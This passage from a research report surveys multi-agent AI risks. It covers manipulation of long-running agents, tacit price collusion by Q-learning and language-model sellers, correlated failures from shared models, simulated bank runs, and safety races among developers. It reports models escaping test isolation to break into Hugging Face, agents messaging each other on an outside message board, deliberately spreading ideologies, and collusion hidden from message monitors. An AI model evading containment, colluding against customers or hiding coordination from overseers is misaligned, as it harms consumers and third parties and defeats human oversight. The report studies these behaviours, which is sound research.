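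### Agents outside controlled experiments

Short tasks leave out much of what happens when agents run for days and interact with many people. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026, *Agents of Chaos*) ran six agents for two weeks, each with long-term memory, an email account and control of its own virtual computer. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

Most of the eleven case studies involve a person manipulating a single agent. In one, a stranger persuaded an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails. Other agents sometimes made matters worse. One researcher convinced an agent to adopt a "constitution" that the researcher could keep editing unnoticed, and the agent shared it with another agent unprompted. Two agents told to answer each other did so for at least nine days, though they used only about 60,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a short novel.

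In other cases agents helped each other. When a researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied. The two then discussed the requests, and the one that had refused warned that they looked like manipulation. The other agreed to be more careful. The same agents also rejected an email from someone who posed as their owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they confirmed it by sending a question to one of the supposedly stolen accounts. Their agreement made them more confident without adding any independent evidence.

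Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. They had no comparison group of isolated agents, so their results don't show whether the agents did worse together than they would have alone.

Operators do not always decide whether their agents form a group. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them during security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its written reasoning, one agent cited its peers' conduct as grounds for continuing. The models were operating under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to discover one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged the misconduct without starting it. Clark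 (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a less severe case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German message board to communicate during a web-search task. Researchers found 18,000 of their posts.

### Useful groups and ideas that failed to spread

Operators use groups of agents because groups can do better work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum and checking each other's findings. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working independently. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its findings were outside the code that Anthropic had assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, both methods found flaws at a similar rate per amount of text processed. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common,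 so an operator would find more by using both.

Groups struggle more when the parts of a job depend on one another. Anthropic told swarms of agents to build a fantasy game, and after 12 hours every swarm had produced a bad one. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents, each with part of the evidence, made worse decisions than a single agent with all of it.

Harmful ideas often fail to spread among agents even when someone designs them to spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six agents on a coding project an ideology and the goal of converting the others. They had first used an automated search to find persuasive wording. Harmless causes such as whale welfare generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running some models, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude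 Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

In a second set-up, agents passed messages along a chain. Some messages asked each agent to carry out a particular action, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these as Haiku 4.5, so resistance to one kind of message does not guarantee resistance to another. But adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune, and warned agents often persuaded infected ones to drop the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the same search found no messages that spread. They saw no evidence of very successful spread on the real Moltbook either. They judge the risk to be real but currently limited.

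Warnings worked much better against the ideology than they did in Vaid's experiments once the grader had accepted a cheat. A likely reason is that an ideology distracts an agent from its task, whereas an accepted cheat helps the agent complete it. If so, bad practices will spread most easily where the environment rewards them, and warnings will be a weak substitute for correcting the reward. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

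## How do pricing agents come to collude without being told to?

Collusion among pricing programs is the best-documented harm from interacting AI that can happen without anyone doing wrong. Each seller tells its software to earn as much as it can, which is legal and ordinary, but customers pay more than they would if the sellers competed. Economists worked out long before AI how sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other.

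### How a high price can last

Suppose two petrol stations stand on the same road, and each chooses a high or a low price every week. The table gives one station's weekly profit in thousands of euros.

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges the high price | 10 | 1 |
| Station charges the low price | 16 | 4 |

If the stations competed for a single week, each would earn more at the low price whatever the other did, so both would charge it and each earn 4. Over many weeks, the other station can respond to a price cut. Suppose each station charges the high price as long as the other does, and switches to the low price for good once the other cuts. Cutting then earns a station 16 instead of 10 that week, but 4 instead of 10 in every later week.

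The choice depends on how much a station values later profits. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of one euro of profit earned next week. Keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, and cutting is worth 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when δ ≥ (16 − 10)/(16 − 4), which is 0.5. Almost any business values next week's profit at more than half of this week's, so both stations charging the high price is an equilibrium. But both charging the low price every week is also an equilibrium, so the theory shows that high prices can last but doesn't show that sellers will reach them.

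The retaliation needn't be permanent. If both stations went back to the high price after two weeks at the low one, a station that cut its price would gain 6 now and lose 6 in each of those weeks, so it would keep the high price if δ were above about 0.62. A slower response makes cutting more attractive. If the rival took T weeks to notice the cut and then retaliated permanently, a station would keep its price high only if δ^T ≥ 0.5. With a δ of 0.9, it would do so if the rival responded within six weeks, but would cut if the rival took seven. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes shortens that delay and so reduces the gain from cutting.

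### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover such an arrangement by trial and error. Their simulated sellers used *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the present and future profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation, and the situation here was the pair of prices from the previous period. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table had 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program corrected the entry it had just used:

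new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves an estimate. Each program usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes chose a price at random to gather information, less often over time. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

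In the main experiment, two sellers earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with competing firms. The share was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. The other program cut its own price in the next period, for example from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54. In most cases, prices were back at their old level after five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money for the program that made them.

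The programs also priced almost competitively when collusion could not be profitable. In this market, permanent retaliation can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.4. With δ at 0.35, the sellers' share of the extra profit fell to 16%, close to the 12% that rounding to the available prices could produce alone.

Learning was slow, however. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If each period lasted five minutes, that would be about eight years, and the sellers would have charged many random prices along the way. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but when the researchers paired programs that had trained with different partners, the sellers' share of the extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less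 than a tenth of the original training time.

Other economists question whether such results show collusion at all. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that too little experimentation can produce prices that merely look collusive. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the program's design, particularly on whether it also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. The forced price cuts are good evidence that the programs of Calvano and colleagues did learn to retaliate, but they can't show how the software sold to real firms behaves.

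### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured the software's effect on margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team measured how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks, the team counted the station as an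 adopter. About 20% of stations met the test, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017.

Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. This works only if the brand's adoption rate has no other effect on the station's margins. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

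Adopting the software raised margins only at stations with competitors, not at local monopolies. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should have helped the monopolies too. In markets where every station had adopted it, stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow an increase.

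Assad and colleagues could not see the software or tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. If the stations had, a common supplier might have coordinated them; if not, separate programs may have learned to respond to each other. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

In a market with two stations, either one could end the high prices alone, so the harm does not perfectly fit the definition of a structural risk. But a new owner would have the same reason to keep prices high. A program that always charged the low price would be a technical fix. Neither owner would want to install it, because in the two-station example that owner would earn 6 more in the first week and 6 less in every later week.

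### Sellers run by language models

Language models don't need the long training that made Q-learning look impractical. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 sellers into a market closely modelled on that of Calvano and colleagues, in runs of 300 periods. Each seller saw the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximise its user's long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also software.

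Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the seller should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to explore aggressive options and stated that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When asked, models given the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed which considerations influenced their pricing.

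To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller's next price rose by about 5% of a monopoly's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, but fear of a price war is only part of the explanation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' plans mentioned price wars. In a later version of the paper, the main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and with sellers that run different algorithms.

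A merchant could use such a pricing agent in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

Lee's October 2026 experiment shows how much the choice of model matters. Lee put four sellers in each market, used the cheapest model from each of four companies with reasoning at the lowest setting, and ran every combination 20 times. Each unit cost the sellers 1. Competing sellers would have charged 1.33 and a monopoly 2.05. The table shows how much of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competing sellers was captured in each case.

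| Sellers in the market | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers did badly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt customers more than a monopoly would have. Four of the Gemini markets also stayed at 3.00, every Gemini seller's opening price. The sellers described this as stable cooperation, although each earned less than half what it would have earned by competing.

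Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Collusion almost disappeared when all four models competed in the same market, but it was stronger in markets that combined Gemini and Claude than in markets with only one of them. None of these differences remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations Lee compared, so the pattern is tentative.

Lee also found surprisingly little retaliation. After the first 30 periods, when a competitor newly undercut a seller, Claude sellers cut their own price in the next period only 18% of the time, and Gemini sellers 22%. DeepSeek sellers profited from this by pricing slightly lower, and they earned more than whichever model they were paired with. Many economists reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. By that standard, some of Lee's markets may show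 inertia instead. Inertia should be easier for a competitor to exploit, but the two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers still captured 73% of the extra profit between them.

### Collusive talk and collusive action

Agents that can talk to each other may openly agree on prices. Anthropic ran a game in which three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had already written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

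Anthropic counts the price matching as collusion too. This evidence is weaker, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed fiercely, and Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

An operator or regulator might hope to catch collusion by reading the agents' messages. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents meant to cooperate on a shared task, such as moving patients between hospitals. Collusion here means that some agents coordinate in a way that harms the group's objective. The study measured it by having an AI judge score the conversations and by calculating *regret*, which is how far the group's result falls below what it achieves in normal operation. If a group normally scores 100 but reaches only 85 because of choices that two members made together, the regret is 15.

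The agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some agents planned in writing to collude but then did not act on the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They also describe hidden collusion, which someone reading only the messages would miss. When they gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to misuse it, most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to collude. The secret channel was a deliberate test, so this result is weak evidence of how often agents collude in ordinary use. But a monitor that reads only messages would raise false alarms and miss real harm.

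### A law that looks for an agreement

Liability for collusion under competition law depends mainly on an agreement between competitors. Firms that agree to fix prices through software break existing law, but Clark and Ershov explained in 2023 that in most jurisdictions a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative does not. Courts have traditionally looked for communication between firms because high prices can have innocent causes. The owner of a German petrol station may have bought pricing software only because it was a good tool, without speaking to a competitor or wanting to.

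American courts and legislatures have concentrated on software that competitors share. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department also sued, and in November 2025 announced a settlement that limits how RealPage may use landlords' confidential data. Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a similar case over room prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court held that competing hotels do not restrain trade merely because each licenses the same pricing software.

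Two states changed their laws in 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others into following the algorithm's recommendations. New York barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them.

These measures make it riskier for competitors to pool confidential data through one supplier. They do much less about sellers whose separate programs watch each other's public prices, as the sellers in most of these experiments did. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* notes that language models can also coordinate without any shared data system. The measures would not change the two petrol stations' profits in the table, so the stations would have the same reason to keep prices high.

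Calvano and colleagues point out that regulators can demand a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager. A regulator could force a price cut and see how the program responds. A matching cut would be weak evidence of collusion, because competitors that aren't colluding match prices too. In the Q-learning experiments, the clearer sign came after small cuts, when both programs priced below the new price and then raised their prices back up together. A test would be less conclusive for language models, because a few words in the instructions can change the prices a seller charges.

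In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested stronger measures in case evidence of algorithmic collusion grew. After a competition violation, firms would have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and the software's suppliers could also become liable. Both rules would give firms a reason to choose software that competes. Penalties can also change how the agents behave. In *Institutional AI* (2026), enforced sanctions reduced collusion among language-model sellers, but an instruction not to collude did not.

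## What happens when many agents share the same model?

The petrol stations kept prices high because each responded to the other. Agents can also do harm together without responding to one another, if something they share makes them fail at the same time. This is called a *correlated failure*. The shared cause can be a model, its training data or the environment the agents work in.

Suppose 100 agents each attempt a task, and each has a 1% chance of failing.

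| Cause of the failures | Chance that ten or more agents fail together |
|---|---|
| Separate causes | about 1 in 13 million |
| A shared cause for a tenth of failures, separate causes for the rest | about 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared cause, which makes all 100 fail | 1 in 100 |

An average of one agent fails per trial in every row, so testing a single agent would give the same result for every row. The average damage is also the same if each failure does the same damage regardless of how many others occur. The difference between the rows matters when people can cope with a few failures but not with many. For example, a bank may be able to repay ten worried customers in a day but not a hundred.

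### A better tool that leaves both firms worse off

Sharing a model can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking if they use it, whereas the two firms' staff make mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

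Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires under one of the standard models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan studied.

| | Competitor uses its staff | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
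| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. This creates a collective-action problem, because each firm gets 6.18 when both use it but would get 6.21 if neither did.

The algorithm helps a firm that hires first, raising the average value of its choice from 7.14 to 7.36. A firm that hires after a competitor with the same algorithm has to take the next candidate on the same list, who is worth 5.00 on average. Its own staff would have found someone worth 5.15, because a fresh ranking can catch a good candidate whom the algorithm placed too low. The firm doesn't know which position it will be in, and the possible gain is larger than the possible loss, so it chooses the algorithm. It has no reason to consider the harm to its competitor, which will find fewer good candidates left.

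Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen no matter how accurate the firms' staff are, given two assumptions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The other is that a firm that hires after its competitor does better if the competitor used a less accurate ranking.

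The proof begins with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the firms' staff, so sharing it has a drawback and no benefit. The algorithm's accuracy is then raised until a firm whose competitor uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own staff. At that point, the firm would do better if its competitor went back to its less accurate staff, so both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both are still worse off than if neither did.

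The result has limits. If the algorithm is much better than the staff, both firms gain from it, and under some patterns of error, sharing it makes no difference or helps. The losses in the paper's examples are also small. In one, three firms each get 0.551 with the algorithm and would get 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) studies a more general version and concludes that monoculture "is not that bad". (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) It proves that firms choosing freely always achieve at least half of the best possible total, though they could still lose up to half. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that, for any pair of candidates, the advice is more likely to be right than wrong.

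### How alike current models are

Organizations that buy models from different developers may still get models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

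Such figures partly reflect the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead models that have little in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how tempting each question's wrong answers were to other models. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the models still failed together more often than chance would explain, with an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

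Tieman and Markou also compared the models' writing by measuring how much better a program could compress two models' answers together than separately. The pairs with the least similar text scored 0.086 for shared failures, and those with the most similar text scored 0.167. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer failures. An operator who wants independent models would therefore have to test for independence.

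Asking several models and taking the majority answer is a common safeguard, but shared mistakes weaken it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but wrong answers sometimes won the vote.

A formula shows how quickly extra models stop helping. If N models make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

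σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Adding models shrinks the term with N but does not change ρ. With ρ at 0.5, 100 models reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones would. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a ρ close to 0.5 when seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. They first removed the part of each decision that responded correctly to a mispriced share. The remaining parts were so similar across models that even an unlimited number of models would only have halved the variance compared with using one model.

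Similarity was greater between more capable models, but sharing a developer made no clear difference. Seven models are a small sample, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a comparable finding that ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Copies of one model can be even more alike. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". That is harmless, but the same conformity can exhaust a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

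Agents running different models might also have flooded the queue, since each agent had a reason to ask often, just as the restaurant-booking agents did. Anthropic reports no comparison with a group of mixed models. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and developers. It also suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules.

### Runs on funds and banks

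Trading programs have already made a fall in prices worse. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. US regulators attributed this "flash crash" partly to a program that sold a large block of futures without regard to price. Other firms' programs passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, and many then stopped trading. The programs reacted to the same prices within moments, even though the firms did not all use the same one.

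Investors' agents could also cause a run on a fund. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, simulated a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could act. Each of the 30 could either withdraw 1 immediately or stay. The fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so every withdrawal hurt the investors who stayed. If W investors withdrew, each of the others received

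2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Everyone staying and everyone withdrawing are then both equilibria. If θ is below 0.5, withdrawing is better whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 staying is.

When Q-learning programs, the kind used in the pricing experiments, replaced the 30 investors, they all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default, so that θ became the probability that the fund's investments paid off, and investors who stayed got nothing if the investments failed. The average payment was the same as before, but the programs now withdrew even at some values of θ above 0.77.

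This happened because of how the programs learned. Each time a program stayed and got nothing, it lowered its estimate of what staying was worth. Once that estimate fell below the guaranteed payment of 1, the program rarely stayed again, so it had little chance to correct an estimate that was too low. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves as well.

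This run was a correlated failure but not a collective-action problem. With θ at 0.8, for instance, staying pays 1.05 on average even if all the others withdraw, so a program that withdraws harms its own investor. Its operator would have a reason to correct that without outside pressure, for example by making the program keep experimenting, although experiments cost money.

Thirty copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model, behaved quite differently. The default risk hardly affected them. Despite identical instructions and minimal randomness, some withdrew and others stayed when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77. In their written reasoning, some copies expected the rest to choose what was best for the group, while others expected caution or prepared for the worst. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all followed the same kind of rule, withdrawing if the estimate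 was below a threshold. Copies of a model may therefore disagree when a problem has several reasonable answers, which makes a complete run less certain but the outcome harder to predict.

Each investor in that experiment decided only once. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) gave 15 copies of a language model deposits at a simulated bank and let them withdraw in any of 12 rounds. Early withdrawals weakened the bank for everyone who remained, so even a few could start a run. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of simulations, although it would have survived if the depositors had stayed.

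Failures fell to 26% when depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. The simulation enforced this requirement, but a real market would need an institution to enforce it. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the results can't show whether a mixed group would have been safer.

### Varying the rules instead of the models

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) directly tests variety among agents in a simulation of automated wealth management. Each client's agent forms views about 20 US shares, trades on those views and applies safety rules. Some agents sell when prices become more volatile, and some halve the client's holdings after a loss of 15%. These rules protect individual clients, but they can make many agents sell at once. Kohli compares this to the crash of October 1987, when investors managed $60–90 billion of shares using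 formulas that required them to sell as the market fell.

In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market. Kohli measured extreme losses by how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases.

| Measure | Change in extreme losses | Change in clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | 0% | 0.0 |
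| Views tailored more closely to each client | +6% | +0.4 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | −2.3 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.4 |
| Different settings for different clients' safety rules | −52% | 0.0 |
| A cap on agents' total trading when it surges | −35% | 0.0 |
| The last three measures together | −63% | +0.4 |

The gains for clients are uncertain, and in further tests Kohli could not distinguish the combined measures' effect on clients from zero. The measures reduced extreme losses much more consistently, by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions.

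Adding more providers did not help because an agent's views mostly move money between shares, which has little effect on the market as a whole, whereas the safety rules make agents sell shares in general. Adding random noise made the agents trade far more, and their clients bore the cost.

Having several providers limited the damage when one of them failed. False information that reached only the dominant provider, which served 80% of agents, pushed the market down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference.

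The simulated agents follow fixed rules and do not run a language model. The simulation also leaves out traders who might buy shares when the agents' selling lowers prices, or who might sell before the agents do. When Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents deepened the fast crash of 2020 by about 8.6 percentage points but did not deepen the slower fall of 2008. The results are better evidence of which measures work than of how large a future crash would be.

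### Who would pay for variety?

Sharing a model can also be useful. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 nearly always agreed to end their conflict over a program, whereas two models trained on different countries' driving rules usually blocked an emergency vehicle. In a simulated market for a single stock, Ross and colleagues found that the price stayed closer to the stock's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

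The benefit depended on the information being right. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline when every agent read comments claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high.

Using more than one model can also increase the total number of failures. Suppose a shared cause makes all 100 agents fail together in 1% of trials, as in the last row of the opening table. Half of them then switch to a second model, whose copies fail together in 1.5% of trials, independently of the first model. All 100 agents now fail in about one trial in 6,700 instead of one in 100. But at least 50 fail in about one trial in 40, and the average number of failures per trial rises from 1 to 1.25. The switch is worthwhile only if losing all 100 agents is far worse than losing 50.

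A company that runs all 100 agents can weigh this tradeoff itself, because it takes both the losses and the gains. When the agents have separate operators, one operator's loss can be another's gain. In the hiring example, a firm that goes back to its own staff while its competitor keeps the algorithm loses 0.04, and the competitor gains 0.20.

Kohli's measures may have the same problem, because all the agents in the simulation adopt them at once. A firm that spread its sales over five days while its competitors sold immediately might get worse prices for its clients. Varying the safety rules costs clients little, but much of the benefit goes to other investors.

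Paying others to keep a system stable may not benefit the payer either. Fu and colleagues also let the bank, or its equivalent in two other simulations, pay participants to commit their money. The participants' results rose from 0.40 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the payer's stayed at about 0.35.

Parties that bear the losses when many operators fail together, such as an insurer that covers all of them or a government that has to rescue banks, have the strongest reason to pay. They would need to know what to measure. Across 240 simulated economies, Kohli found that the concentration of model providers did not help predict later extreme losses, while an index based on the agents' total trading and its effect on prices explained 56% of the variation in those losses. A regulator that only limited each provider's market share would therefore reduce the damage from one provider's failure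 but do little about agents that all sell under the same rule.

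## Why does competition between AI developers weaken safety?

Competition pushes AI developers to be less cautious. A developer that spends another month testing a model gives its rivals a month to get ahead, while much of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a short mathematical model that later researchers have built on.

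### A race with one winner

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The *enmity* e is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

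A larger µ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking. When µ is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping every precaution, but when µ is 10, doing so helps very little.

In one case, two teams compete with µ and e both at 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both take every precaution, there is no disaster and each team's expected payoff is 0.50. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.54. The other team's expected payoff drops to 0.32, so it has a reason to cut safety as well.

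The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. A further cut of 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 0.01, which would add 0.005 to its expected payoff because an AI built at that level succeeds half the time. But the cut would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which would subtract the same 0.005. At this equilibrium the chance of a disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both were careful.

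With n teams and enmity e, the risk is 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. When µ and e are both 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. Each of the five teams would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so it bears less of the risk that it adds. Lowering e to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas with e at 1.

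| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Close races are the most dangerous because a leader that knows how far ahead it is will keep only as much safety as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.2, its safety can't exceed 0.2. With any more, the second team could overtake it and still have some safety left.

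Adding teams can reduce risk. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for real companies.

### How a safety technique can buy speed

In this model, a new safety technique may fail to reduce the risk. Suppose researchers publish a filter that gives both teams in the first example 0.2 of safety without slowing them down. If the teams kept all their other precautions, their safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. But at 0.7, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.007 and still loses only 0.005. Both teams therefore drop other precautions until their safety is back at 0.5. The risk of disaster is the same as before the filter, and the AI arrives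 sooner.

A different technique might halve the time each precaution takes. Cutting safety by 0.01 would then raise a team's chance of winning by only 0.005, so even a team at full safety would not benefit from the cut.

| Situation | Speed each team gives up | Safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technique | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Filter adds 0.2, teams choose their other precautions | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |
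| Filter adds 0.2, a regulator makes teams keep their other precautions | 0.5 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Filter adds 0.6, teams choose their other precautions | 0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Every precaution takes half as long | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

The small filter fails because it does not make the next precaution any less burdensome. The large filter helps because the teams run out of other precautions to drop. To know whether its safety research will make the industry safer, a developer would have to ask whether competitors will use it to test more or to do the same amount of testing in less time.

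### Is it really a race?

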